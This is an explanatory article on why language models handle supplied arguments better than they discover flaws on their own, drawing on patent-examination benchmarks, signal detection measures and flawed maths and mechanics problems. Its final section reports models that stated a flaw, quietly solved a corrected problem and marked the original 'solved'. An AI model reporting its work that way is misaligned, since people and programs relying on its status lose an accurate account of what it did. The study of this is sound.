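# Why language models may answer a supplied argument better than they produce a new one

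## What counts as responding and what counts as initiating

People use large language models to review papers, examine patent applications and look for mistakes in proofs and code. Some researchers who test models on this work report that they do well when given an objection or a faulty argument to answer, and worse when they must work out for themselves what is wrong or what needs saying. In *PatRe*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of patent cases, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the first "reactive defense" and the second "proactive problem discovery".

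That description covers several comparisons. A test may give the model more information for one task than for the other, reveal through its wording that there is a mistake to find, or grade the two tasks by different standards.

### Prompts, training and reasoning

A prompt is the input to a model. In a chat, it contains all the user's messages and the model's replies so far, and often standing instructions from whoever set up the system.

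The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward may depend on human preferences or on an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. These rewards can favor some kinds of reply over others, so post-training is a natural place to look for the cause of any gap between answering an argument and finding one.

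A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" at once and then defends that answer line by line. A reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chooses the coffee beans. A reasoning model can therefore propose an answer and then object to it, so it may end up responding to its own proposals even when the task gave it nothing to respond to.

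### Judges, hits and false alarms

Most of the replies discussed here are paragraphs of argument, which no simple program can mark. Human graders do it well, but they are expensive and hard to find in large numbers, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) lists the known biases of such judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the judge's own output. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that a judge can return the same score every time and still favor whichever answer comes first. Scores for two different tasks are also hard to compare. If a judge gives a model's rebuttals an average of 7 out of 10 under one rubric and its critiques a 5 under another, the two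 numbers are on different scales, and the difference between them may reveal little about the model.

Two rates work better when the question is only whether a text contains a flaw. The hit rate is the share of flawed texts in which the model reports the flaw. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts in which it reports a flaw. A model that objects to every text scores 100% on both, so it is useless as a checker.

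Suppose a tester gives two models 100 short arguments, 50 flawed and 50 sound. Model A objects to 45 of the flawed ones and 40 of the sound ones. Model B objects to 30 of the flawed ones and only 5 of the sound ones. Model A has the higher hit rate, 90% against 60%, but Model B gives the right verdict in 75 cases and Model A in 55. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers started and psychologists took over, measures the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart as

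d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For Model A this gives 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, and for Model B 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. The theory treats readiness to report a flaw at all as a separate quantity, response bias. A sentry in wartime raises the alarm at fainter shapes than the same sentry in peacetime, and so catches more intruders and shoots at more bushes, with no improvement in eyesight. A prompt that warns of errors could act on a model in just this way.

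To count as a hit, a reply should also name the right flaw. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of faulty prompts, records separately whether a reply tries to identify an error and whether the error it names is the real one.

### A memo with a flaw in it

Consider a short memo from a drug company:

> Sixty adults with new lower back pain took Drug A every day for six weeks. At the end, 45 of the 60 had less pain than at the start. Drug A therefore relieves back pain.

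The trial had no control group of comparable patients who went without the drug. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), control groups have one major purpose: to separate the effects of the treatment from those of the natural course of the disease, the expectations of patients and observers, or other treatment. Any of these could account for the 45 patients. New back pain often fades by itself, people who take a pill expect to feel better, and some of the sixty may have been seeing a physiotherapist. The memo's conclusion might still be true, but its evidence does not establish it.

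A missing control group is not always a flaw. Imagine a second memo, in which sixty patients receive Drug B before surgery, all sixty lose consciousness within a minute, and the company concludes that Drug B is a general anesthetic. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for that result. The FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) does not accept uncontrolled studies as the sole basis for approving a claim that a drug works, but it allows comparison with past experience in special cases, such as general anesthetics, whose effect is self-evident. A model that has learned to object whenever a control group is missing would score a hit on the Drug A memo and a false alarm on the Drug B memo.

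### Five tasks from one memo

A reactive task is one whose input contains an argument, an objection or a candidate answer that the reply must address. A proactive task is one in which the model must itself find what needs saying, with no objection or candidate in the input. ("Proactive" also describes assistants that offer help nobody asked for, the sense in which Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, use it, and that is a different matter.)

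A tester can turn the back-pain trial into at least five tasks.

| Task | What the model receives | Instruction | What it must write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyze from scratch | The facts of the trial, without the company's conclusion | "What do these results show about Drug A?" | An analysis |
| Assess | The memo | "Assess this memo." | A verdict with reasons |
| Find the error | The memo | "Find the error in this memo." | The flaw, with an explanation |
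| Repair | The memo, with its last sentence marked as the faulty one | "Correct this memo." | A sound memo |
| Answer an objection | The memo and an objection: "New back pain often clears up without treatment." | "Reply to this objection." | A defense or a concession |

Only the analysis from scratch is proactive under these definitions. The model gets data on sixty patients and a count, and must identify the missing comparison without a claim to respond to. In the other four tasks, someone has already drawn a conclusion.

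Assessing the memo is hard to classify. It is reactive because the memo is an argument and the reply must address it, but nobody has told the model what is wrong with the memo, or that anything is, so the model must still do most of the discovery. Looking for defects in other material, such as the description of an invention or program code, counts as proactive here because the material is neither an argument nor a candidate answer to a question, even though the model has plenty of text to work from. The two labels are therefore too coarse to serve as an explanation. A task that one writer calls "reactive" can require more discovery than a task that another calls "proactive", and the comparison becomes clear only when one asks exactly what changed between the two tests.

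### Four things that can vary

The most obvious of these is what the tester supplies. Moving down the table, the model receives the facts, then an inference from them, then either the place where the inference fails or an objection that nearly states the reason. *Repair* with a marked sentence follows a design in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which splits self-correction into finding a mistake and correcting the output, and tests correction by giving the model the mistake's true location. Given only the location, the model still has to see why "therefore" fails before it can write something better, perhaps that 45 patients improved while taking Drug A and that the trial cannot show why. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) varies the content of the objection, giving models a challenger's full reasoning, a truncated version, the bare rival answer, or little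 more than "Are you sure?" All of these make the task reactive by definition, but "Are you sure?" leaves nearly all of it to the model, which has to find the grounds for doubt itself.

The wording of an instruction can also carry information. Elbourne (2021), in *Presupposition, assertion, and definite descriptions*, describes a family of theories on which a phrase like "the F" presupposes that there is exactly one F. On that account, "Find the error in this memo" presupposes exactly one error. A model that accepts that presupposition has reason to stop after finding one flaw, and to invent one if the memo is sound. "Assess this memo" contains no such phrase, but it may not be neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes presuppositions that particular words trigger from those that belong to the conversation, and a reader may well guess that anyone who asks for an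 assessment has doubts.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) varies this presupposition while keeping the text fixed. One prompt asks whether a four-sentence passage has any grammatical errors, another says that it has some, and a third says that it has exactly N. Other prompts give a number that is two too high or, as far as the true count allows, two too low. Even the open question comes with a standing instruction that gives the model the role of a grammar error detection assistant, so it does not test what a model reports when nothing in the prompt suggests a flaw.

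Authorship is easier to overlook. Chat systems label each turn of a conversation as the user's or the model's, and a tester can put the same memo, word for word, under either label. It may appear in the user's message, as the user's own work or a colleague's, or in an earlier turn under the model's label, as something the model has already said. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) uses the same technique for another purpose. The experimenters cut off a model's answer where it first goes wrong, insert the correct answer, and return the result as the model's own unfinished turn for it to continue.

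Finally, tasks differ in the kind of output they require. "Is this memo sound?" takes a one-word answer, and random guessing gets it right half the time on a balanced set. Guessing is very unlikely to identify a specific flaw, such as a missing control group. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures whether a model can tell that its output contains an error, locate the error, and produce a corrected solution. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) separates more tasks. Models write critiques of an answer, judge whether the answer has any flaw, judge whether a given critique points to a legitimate shortcoming, and write an improved answer with or without a critique in hand. The two versions of the improvement task can be compared cleanly because they require the same kind of output and differ only in the supplied critique. A comparison between a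 yes-or-no judgment and a page of analysis is much harder to interpret.

### Critiquing an argument and answering an objection

Finding the error in the memo and replying to the objection about back pain are both reactive, and it is tempting to treat success at one as evidence about the other. They are close to opposite jobs. A critique identifies a specific flaw in a text and explains it. A rebuttal contests stated objections point by point. *RebuttalAgent* (2026), which concerns authors' replies to peer reviewers, defines the task of answering as

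r = G(M, R, c)

where the model G produces a reply r from the manuscript M, a review R and one target comment c. A critic of the same manuscript starts with M alone and has to come up with c. What the critic must produce, the respondent receives.

Critiques and replies can also be judged by different standards. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has raters score a critique from 0 to 1, chiefly by how far it refutes the argument, so a critique that misses the real problem scores badly however well it reads. The model judge in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) labels each demand in a critic's challenge as answered, conceded, partly met or dropped, under explicit instructions to ignore which side is right. Suppose the drug company replies to the objection that its sixty patients had been in steady pain for two weeks before the trial, so recovery without treatment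 was unlikely. The judge would label the demand "answered" because the reply addresses it and gives a reason. The memo is still unsound, because two weeks of pain do not show how the next six would have gone. A model could be very good at replies of this sort but poor at seeing what is wrong with the memo. A model that is good at criticism may also reply badly, giving way to a mistaken objection because it comes from the user.

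Going from either job to composing an answer with no opponent is a larger step. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) tests scientific argument with separate tasks for rebutting reviewers and for freely composing an answer.

### The claim in a form that evidence could refute

The version of the claim worth testing concerns what a model does with the supplied text beyond repeating it. The weakest version is almost too obvious to test, since a model will mention recovery without treatment more often when the prompt already mentions it.

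The claim can be tested on a set of cases like Drug A and Drug B, half of which support the conclusion in question. In one run, the model gets only the facts of each case and is asked what they show. In a second run, it gets the same facts with someone's argument or objection attached. The attached text is wrong half the time, so always agreeing with it does no better than chance. The final verdicts in both runs are graded against the same answer key. If the claim is right, a larger share of verdicts should be correct in the second run, though this may be true of some models and not others. Equal shares would count against the claim, and so would a rise in hits offset by an equal rise in false alarms.

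## Patent examination: answering a rejection versus writing one

In patent examination, an examiner writes the rejection and the applicant answers it. The application contains numbered claims, each a sentence that sets out what the patent would cover as a combination of features. The examiner compares the claims with prior art, the earlier publications that might show the invention is not new, and sends back an office action, a written decision that gives the legal grounds for any rejection. The applicant argues, amends the claims, or both, and the exchange continues until the office allows the claims or the applicant gives up.

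Suppose a claim covers a tripod leg with a telescoping tube, a clamp and a spring. If one older patent discloses all three features, the claim fails for lack of novelty (section 102 of the US patent statute). If one document shows the tube and the clamp and another shows the spring, the examiner can reject the claim as obvious (section 103), but has to argue that a skilled person would have combined the two documents' features. A claim can also fail because it covers something nobody may patent, such as an abstract idea (section 101), or because it is unclear or the rest of the application doesn't describe it adequately (section 112).

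### The PatRe experiment

For PatRe, Wang and colleagues collected the examination histories of 480 recent US patents, which contain 1,075 office actions, and tested ten language models as both patent examiner and applicant's attorney. As examiner, a model receives the current claims and writes an office action. For prior art, it either relies on its own knowledge alone, receives the references from the real examination (including some that the applicant cited and the examiner considered), or receives a pool of ten documents that mixes real references with keyword search results. As attorney, a model receives the claims, the references and the human examiner's office action, and drafts a reply.

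A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored every document from 1 to 10 for soundness, clarity, constructiveness, completeness and style. Three doctoral students in intellectual property then scored 100 of the office actions and 100 of the rebuttals, from seven of the models, without knowing which model wrote each one. The table gives the averages, and for office actions it includes only those the models wrote when given the real references.

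| Model | Office action (judge) | Rebuttal (judge) | Office action (human) | Rebuttal (human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.89 | 9.18 | 3.59 | 6.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.34 | 8.37 | 4.33 | 5.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 8.34 | 3.68 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.37 | 8.29 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.11 | 7.09 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.65 | 5.47 | 3.14 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.40 | 4.59 | – | – |
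| Gemma 3 12B | 3.59 | 4.58 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.07 | 3.71 | 2.61 | 5.13 |

All ten models scored higher on rebuttals than on office actions, but the gap varied widely. The judge scored GPT-5-mini's rebuttals 4.29 points higher than its office actions, and Llama 3.1 8B's only 0.64 higher. Office action scores all fell within two points of each other, while rebuttal scores ranged over more than five. GPT-5-mini's replies addressed 90.5% of the examiner's points, and GPT-4o-mini's addressed 27.8%. So the weaker models in this group did both tasks badly, and the stronger ones were better mainly at answering.

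The gap is also mostly in substance. GPT-5-mini's office actions were already well written, scoring 7.77 for clarity and 7.84 for style, and its rebuttals scored a little under two points higher on each. The rebuttals scored much higher than the office actions on soundness (8.71 versus 3.07), completeness (9.12 versus 3.14) and constructiveness (8.78 versus 2.65).

### Two meanings of soundness

Those last numbers come from two different rubrics. For an office action, the judge compares the model's text with the real one and treats any contradiction as a critical failure. If the model picks the wrong outcome (allowance, non-final rejection or final rejection), soundness is capped at 3. For a rebuttal, soundness means how specifically the reply addresses the examiner's points. The judge also sees the real rebuttal, but the rubric sets no cap for departing from it, so a rebuttal can score well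 on soundness and still be wrong.

It is possible to check how much work the cap does. With the real references, GPT-5-mini chose the right outcome in 50.0% of cases. Let w be its average soundness when the outcome was wrong and c its average when the outcome was right. Then

0.5w + 0.5c = 3.07, so c = 6.14 − w.

If the judge followed the rule, w lies between 0 and 3, and c lies between about 3.1 and 6.1. Even 6.1 is well below the rebuttals' 8.71, so the cap does not explain the whole gap. Soundness does not explain it all either, because the other four scores average 5.35 for GPT-5-mini's office actions and 9.29 for its rebuttals.

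Other features of the office-action rubric still lower scores. The judge must penalize a correct outcome that rests on incorrect readings of the prior art. This is fair, but the standard is one examiner's reasoning, and another combination of documents might support the same rejection equally well. The cap also applies to procedural errors, so a model that found exactly the right defects but wrongly called the rejection final could score no more than 3 for soundness. Llama 3.3 70B matched the real outcome in just 9.7% of cases, and in 37.47% of its errors it called a non-final rejection final.

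The human raters used the same two sets of criteria, so their scores cannot remove this difference. But their scores do show that the gap was not an artifact of the model judge. All seven models they scored did better on rebuttals, by an average of 2.3 points. The judge's average gap for the same seven models was 2.4 points.

The judge and the humans agreed much less on individual models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge found a gap of 4 points, while the humans' scores were 4.33 and 5.05, a gap of 0.72. For Llama 3.1 8B, the humans found a gap of 2.5 points and the judge found almost none. A hundred documents across seven models is only about fourteen of each kind per model, so DeepSeek's result may be partly noise, but it is still a reason not to read much into the exact size of any one model's gap.

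Human raters gave rebuttals higher clarity scores than rejections in all seven cases, by between 0.87 and 2.75 points. Clarity is the quality that the two rubrics define most similarly, as readable, professional writing, and having to discover a defect should not make prose much harder to read. Muddled analysis may lead to muddled writing, or raters who dislike a document may mark it down on everything. Either way, the averages probably contain some difference that has little to do with finding flaws. A shared scoring scale would help to separate that difference from the effect of having to find them.

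### What the attorney gets that the examiner does not

The rebuttal prompt contains the examiner's whole analysis, including which claims fail, on what ground, and over which documents. Its instructions narrow the task further by requiring the model to address only the grounds the examiner raised, in the same order, and by suggesting replies to an obviousness rejection, such as that nobody had a reason to combine the documents. Where the examiner has already explained how to overcome the rejection, by saying in the office action that a narrower claim would be allowable, the model is instructed to write the narrower wording into the main claim.

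A human attorney with that file would also have an easier task than the examiner who compiled it. The raters scored only generated documents, so we can't tell how much lower real examiners would score than real attorneys under these rubrics.

Supplying prior art barely changed the overall quality of the office actions. Averaged over the ten models, the judge's score was 3.93 with no prior art, 3.94 with the real references and 3.91 with the mixed pool. The references did raise the share of cited legal grounds that matched the examiner's, from 44% to 53%. If the supplied text makes rebuttals better, the useful part is probably the argument in it, because the documents alone had little effect on overall quality.

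One reason for caution is that the instructions Wang and colleagues print for all three settings include a rule against citing any specific prior art publication. When the references are supplied, the prompt also includes an instruction to select the most pertinent ones and map each claim onto them. If the models received both instructions, the prompt partly contradicted itself.

One of the published rebuttals, for an application on a myxoma virus for treating cancer, is specific but not strong. The model conceded that an earlier patent describes a myxoma virus engineered to weaken its M153 protein and to express a cytokine, a signaling protein of the immune system. It then wrote that the patent does not describe a disrupted M153 gene combined with a gene for a cytokine. There may be a distinction, because a protein can be weakened without disrupting its gene, but it is slight, and the model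 had already conceded most of the point. The reply still names the claims, the document and the features, which earns credit under the soundness criterion.

The choice of cases also helps the attorney. Every history in the set ended in a granted patent, so the applicant eventually overcame every rejection, by argument or amendment. A set with abandoned applications would contain rejections that had no good answer, and for those a fluent defense would be a worse guide to the truth. The same choice hurts an examiner who objects too readily, because each history ends with claims that the office allowed.

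The examiner's task is also partly reactive. At most 480 of the 1,075 office actions can be the first in their history. The other 595, or 55%, come after an earlier round. In these later rounds, the model receives the previous office action and the applicant's reply, and must judge whether each of the applicant's arguments is persuasive. If models are better at answering arguments than producing them, they should score higher in later rounds than in first ones. The published averages combine the rounds, so they don't show whether this is true, but the data for the comparison exist.

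The models in PatRe were worse at writing office actions than rebuttals. Both tasks start from a long supplied document and end in a long piece of legal prose, but the writer of a rebuttal answers grounds of dispute that somebody has already stated, while the writer of an office action must find them. Because an office action is itself a critique, this result does not show that models are good at criticism and poor at producing something of their own.

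### Too many objections

The models in PatRe overlooked some defects, but more often they objected where the real examiner had not. Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of error for each legal ground.

| Legal ground | Objections invented | Objections missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility (section 101) | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| Novelty (section 102) | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Obviousness (section 103) | 47.6% | 7.6% |
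| Clarity and description (section 112) | 60.0% | 19.9% |

The first column is probably the share of the models' objections that were wrong, which would fit the precision of about 53% above. Models missed fewer than one in thirteen of the examiner's obviousness rejections, but they also made nearly as many false obviousness rejections as correct ones. Eligibility looks worst partly because such rejections are rare, at 55 of the 1,024 grounds in the data, so even occasional false alarms can outnumber the correct rejections.

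The same habit makes the accuracy figures less impressive than they look. Given the real references, the models other than Llama 3.3 70B matched the examiner's outcome in 43% to 50% of cases, and the best result in any setting was 52.8%. Allowances make up 44.6% of the office actions in the data, and final and non-final rejections make up 54.6%. A program that allowed everything would therefore have scored about as well as several of the models, and one that rejected everything and chose correctly between final and non-final would have scored 54.6%, higher than any of them.

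The bias persisted even though the examiner's prompt includes an instruction not to assume a rejection merely because the model is an examiner. The prompt also creates some of the pressure to reject, because the model receives the claims without the specification (the application's full description of the invention) and is not allowed to mention missing information or ask for more. In one published example, the model rejects all ten claims for an extendable support leg because the specification does not adequately explain the clamping mechanism, although the model had never seen the specification. A careful human examiner in the same position would have asked for the rest of the file.

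Errors of this kind can account for a good deal of apparent severity, as Kashani (2026), in *QuantumNovelty*, found with a simulated panel of patent examiners. The panel initially raised rejections against 14 of 14 granted quantum-computing patents, at an average of 17.6 claims each. Three faults then came to light:

- The program that converted the panel's prose into a structured record was turning some allowances into rejections.
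- Some of the supposed prior art was newer than the patents.
- The panel had not received the specifications.

After repairs, the panel allowed five of nine patents and rejected an average of 1.8 claims, none for lack of novelty or for obviousness. The second sample differed from the first, so the results don't show how much each repair contributed to the improvement. The test also used only granted patents, so a panel that allowed everything would have scored perfectly. Still, a model's rejection of every patent is a reason to check the software before drawing conclusions about the model.

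Models do not always lean toward rejection. In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) built a test, FiNE-Patents, from European examination records. A model receives the first claim of an application and the closest earlier document, and decides whether the claim is novel over that document. Half of the claims are novel. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers without extended reasoning classified 3.2% of them as novel. The reasoning version classified 69.1% as novel, and 88.5% when it examined each feature of the claim separately before deciding.

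The rule for novelty may partly explain that last jump. A claim lacks novelty only if the earlier document discloses every one of its features, so overlooking a single disclosure is enough to make an old invention look new. Claims in the dataset average about six features. If a model had a 10% chance of overlooking each disclosure, and treated one undisclosed feature as decisive, it would call 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the old claims novel. This cannot fully explain the results, because the figure for the larger Qwen3.5-397B moved in the opposite direction under the same procedure, from 50.8% to 30.2%. The share of rejections evidently depends on the model, on whether it reasons first and on how the tester divides the task.

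### Advocates and arbiters

Wang and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that current models are naturally suited to persuasive advocacy and the role of patent attorney, but struggle with the impartial deduction that an examiner's job requires.

The idea has some support, since a model that invents conflicts with prior art to reject a good application is behaving like opposing counsel. Training on human approval could also plausibly favor persuasive writing, though PatRe does not test that.

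But PatRe's two tasks differ in two ways. The attorney is partisan and receives the objections, while the examiner is meant to be impartial and, at least in the first round, has to find them. The examiner's task may be harder because it requires impartiality or because it requires finding the objections. Both explanations predict the same result, so comparing the two tasks can't show which is correct.

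The two explanations make different predictions about two other jobs. A competitor's attorney attacks a patent and must find the grounds without help. Models should do well at this if they are natural advocates, and badly if discovery is the obstacle. The predictions are reversed for a neutral judge, who decides between stated objections and stated replies. PatRe's later-round office actions are fairly close to the judge's job, which is another reason to want separate scores for them. The model does poorly in one published example, where it rejects claims 1 to 10 and several others for lack of novelty, rejects more as obvious, and then writes that claims 1 and 26, both of which it has just rejected, are in condition for allowance.

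*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal disputes, uses part of this design. Four models write arguments as advocates, once from the facts and a statement of the central legal question, and once with a summary of the arguments that the real parties made. Comparing the two sets would show how much advocates gain from supplied reasoning while their role stays fixed.

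*The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether a model is consistently strict or lenient as an examiner. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B the files of 100 appealed applications and varied a numerical profile in the prompt that set traits such as strictness and seniority. Under a neutral profile, 41.6% of decisions favored the applicant, either granting the patent or inviting amendments. Raising strictness alone lowered this to 8.0%. Across all the profiles, the share ranged from 7.0% to 99.5%.

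The strict examiners were expected to reject more applications, because their prompt tells them to resolve uncertainty toward rejection. The size of the effect is more informative. The same model, given the same files, can reject almost everything or almost nothing, so its threshold for rejection seems to depend on its instructions. Reminders of supervision also had an effect. When Jang and colleagues told the simulated examiners about quality audits and the career consequences of mistakes, favorable decisions by the moderate profiles fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

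The simulated examiners barely distinguished rejections that the US patent appeal board had upheld from those it had reversed. When the board had upheld the original rejection, an average of 61.3% of the simulated examiners also rejected the application. When the board had reversed it, 56.6% still did. Treating those figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.12, where zero means no discrimination. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since appealed cases tend to be hard and the extreme profiles reject or accept nearly everything regardless of merit. Even so, it suggests that telling the model to be more lenient would correct the number of rejections without doing much to help it reject the right applications.

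Jang and colleagues' result therefore counts against part of the advocacy explanation. A bias that a prompt can reverse is poor evidence that models are unsuited to impartial roles. The models still have trouble telling good applications from bad ones, which would hamper both an honest arbiter and a partisan who had to find the winning ground without help.

### Newer systems and the search for prior art

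PatRe tested no frontier models. Its best performer was GPT-5-mini, and most of the others were small or already old when the study appeared in May 2026. Much of the same team has since built a harder examination task, PatEx-Gym, described in *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gives an agent 1,000 applications as first filed, with their full descriptions, and lets the agent search a collection of just over a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. The agent chooses its own queries, opens the documents that look promising and writes the first office action. There is no earlier round to respond to, so the whole task is proactive.

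Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in PatEx-Gym, 7.34 out of 10, and reached the examiner's decision in 87.0% of cases. A sixth of that score rewards correctly formatted files. If Opus 5 earned all of those points, the three model judges gave the content about 7 out of 10, well above the 4.89 that GPT-5-mini's office actions received in PatRe. The two figures come from different judges, documents and tools, so comparing them does not measure progress precisely, but it does make it unsafe to assume that PatRe's low scores apply to current models. PatEx-Gym has no rebuttal task, so it does not measure whether Opus 5 answers rejections better than it writes them.

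Decision accuracy needs even more careful reading. Qwen3.5-9B matched the examiner's decision in 44.3% of cases in PatRe with the real references, and in 81.9% of cases in PatEx-Gym. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the tests. PatEx-Gym uses only first office actions, so it leaves out the allowances that end a case after several rounds. A tendency to reject, which greatly lowers a model's accuracy in PatRe, could raise it here. The best accuracy, Qwen3.6-27B's 87.6%, is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the 1,000 cases were rejections. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the decision alone does not capture the quality of an examination, and the same model's overall score was 5.96.

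The clearer weakness is in finding the evidence. Opus 5's searches returned 48.7% of the references that the human examiners had cited. It opened 35.6% of them and relied on 32.4% in its office action. These figures somewhat understate its success, since an agent may sometimes make the same case with a different document. The search tools also seem partly responsible. A specialized patent search model, used without an agent, returned 46.0% of the examiners' cited patents in its first 100 results, and Opus 5 found 45.7% through repeated searches when also limited to 100 results.

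*PatentAgentBench* (2026) reports that agents have the same difficulty retrieving a complete set of relevant patents. They also have trouble matching a claim's requirements to evidence and producing documents that meet professional standards. These failings weaken their legal arguments, so patent agents apparently can't be relied on for strong advocacy either.

Models can be trained to search better. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,000 records of a larger model's searches. The share of examiner-cited references that its searches found rose from 23.2% to 38.7%, and its overall score rose from 3.79 to 5.41. So at least some of the shortfall in discovery depends on training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are inherently suited to answering arguments rather than producing them.

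FiNE-Patents gives the model the right earlier document, so it doesn't have to search, but the task is still difficult. The best single-pass accuracy was 69.1%, from Qwen3.5-397B, or 70.7% when Knappich and colleagues combined several attempts, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested only open-weight models from the Qwen family, so a frontier model might do better. A simple classifier that saw only the claim scored 75.2%, because wording such as "characterized in that" tends to enter a claim during amendment and so indicates the answer. The language models showed little sign of using that shortcut, but it is a problem for any benchmark built from historical claims.

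Knappich and colleagues also tried supplying the exact passages that the examiner had cited. This barely helped Qwen3-30B, which reached 61.6% with the passages and 61.4% when it read the whole document and judged the claim in one step. Even with the right passage, the model still has to work out whether a description of, say, a "locking collar" discloses the clamp in the claim. In a written rejection, the examiner has already made that connection, and the applicant's attorney only has to dispute it.

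## Noticing a flaw unasked, when told to look, and when shown where it is

A model examining patent applications has reason to expect defects, but most people who ask a chatbot a question don't mention any, so the model has to notice a flaw in the question without help. A user might instead tell the model to check the question first, or point to the sentence that is wrong. If a model finds few flaws without help but many when told to check, it may have been able to find them all along. If it does well only when shown where the flaw is, it can repair mistakes but has trouble finding them.

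### With and without an instruction to check

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models notice flaws unasked and when told to look, using PCBench, a set of 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors. Half of the problems contain a contradiction, which is either explicit or requires some working out to find. In one explicit case, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%. In the other half, the error is in a worked solution, and the user asks the model to finish the solution or explain another part of it. The models received each flawed problem twice, once on its own and once with the instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering" and a request to report any.

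Across 15 models, the average detection rate was 26% without an instruction to look for flaws and 66% with it. GPT-4o went from 11.0% to 57.4%. DeepSeek-V3, which did best without the instruction, went from 40.5% to 68.8%. o4-mini had the largest gap, going from 4.0% to 74.2%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but later experiments have tried to explain the pattern.

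A low unprompted score on PCBench can include cases where the flaw did not mislead the model. One partial solution gives a salon discount as $75 × 0.2 = $30, then subtracts the correct $15. DeepSeek-V3 wrote $15, reached the right total of $90 and never mentioned the $30. Li and colleagues count that as a failure because the reply did not report the error. The omission would matter to a student who wanted to learn from the mistake, but probably not to a customer who wanted to know the price.

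The instructed scores have a more serious weakness, because Li and colleagues never told the models to check a sound problem. They kept the sound version of every problem but used it only to compare the lengths of replies. So o4-mini could have scored 74.2% by checking carefully or by complaining about nearly everything when told to look for errors.

### Impossible problems in mechanics

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests 14 models on 30 pairs of hard mechanics problems. Each pair has a sound version and a flawed twin, in which one changed number or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this. In the flawed twin, the gauge shows that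 the same end has dropped by 2.84 mm. Two independent numerical methods confirmed the answers and showed that the flawed twins were impossible.

The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed. However, each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", a faint hint that some problems might not be solvable. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer.

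Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed twins and none of the sound versions. Among older and smaller models, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven flawed twins, Sonnet 5 three and Haiku 4.5 two. The best models therefore no longer show the failure that Li and colleagues found in 2025, at least on this material, but it was still common in models in use in 2026.

Differences in skill at mechanics explain only part of the gap in how often the models reject flawed problems. GPT-5.5 rejected the flawed version in 28 of the 30 pairs and Opus 4.8 in seven, although Opus 4.8 solved more of a separate set of 25 hard problems (19, compared with 16 for GPT-5.5). Opus 4.8 also solved the sound version in 25 of the 30 pairs, but it rejected the flawed version in only five of those 25.

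The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed twins but also 14 of the sound versions, each time citing the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand. Its rejections therefore don't show that it had found the flaws.

### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed 12 flawed twins between them, although their replies stated the flaw in every case. In 11 cases the model then corrected the problem, solved the corrected version and marked the original "solved". With the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and gave the right solution for a beam with its end in the air. Eight of the 11 replies set aside a gauge reading in this way. In the twelfth case, Opus 5 kept calculating with a load that the beam could not bear.

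An engineer who read one of these replies would learn that something was wrong with the gauge, but a program that read only the status would pass the problem along as solved. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, outside the structured answer that the program would use.

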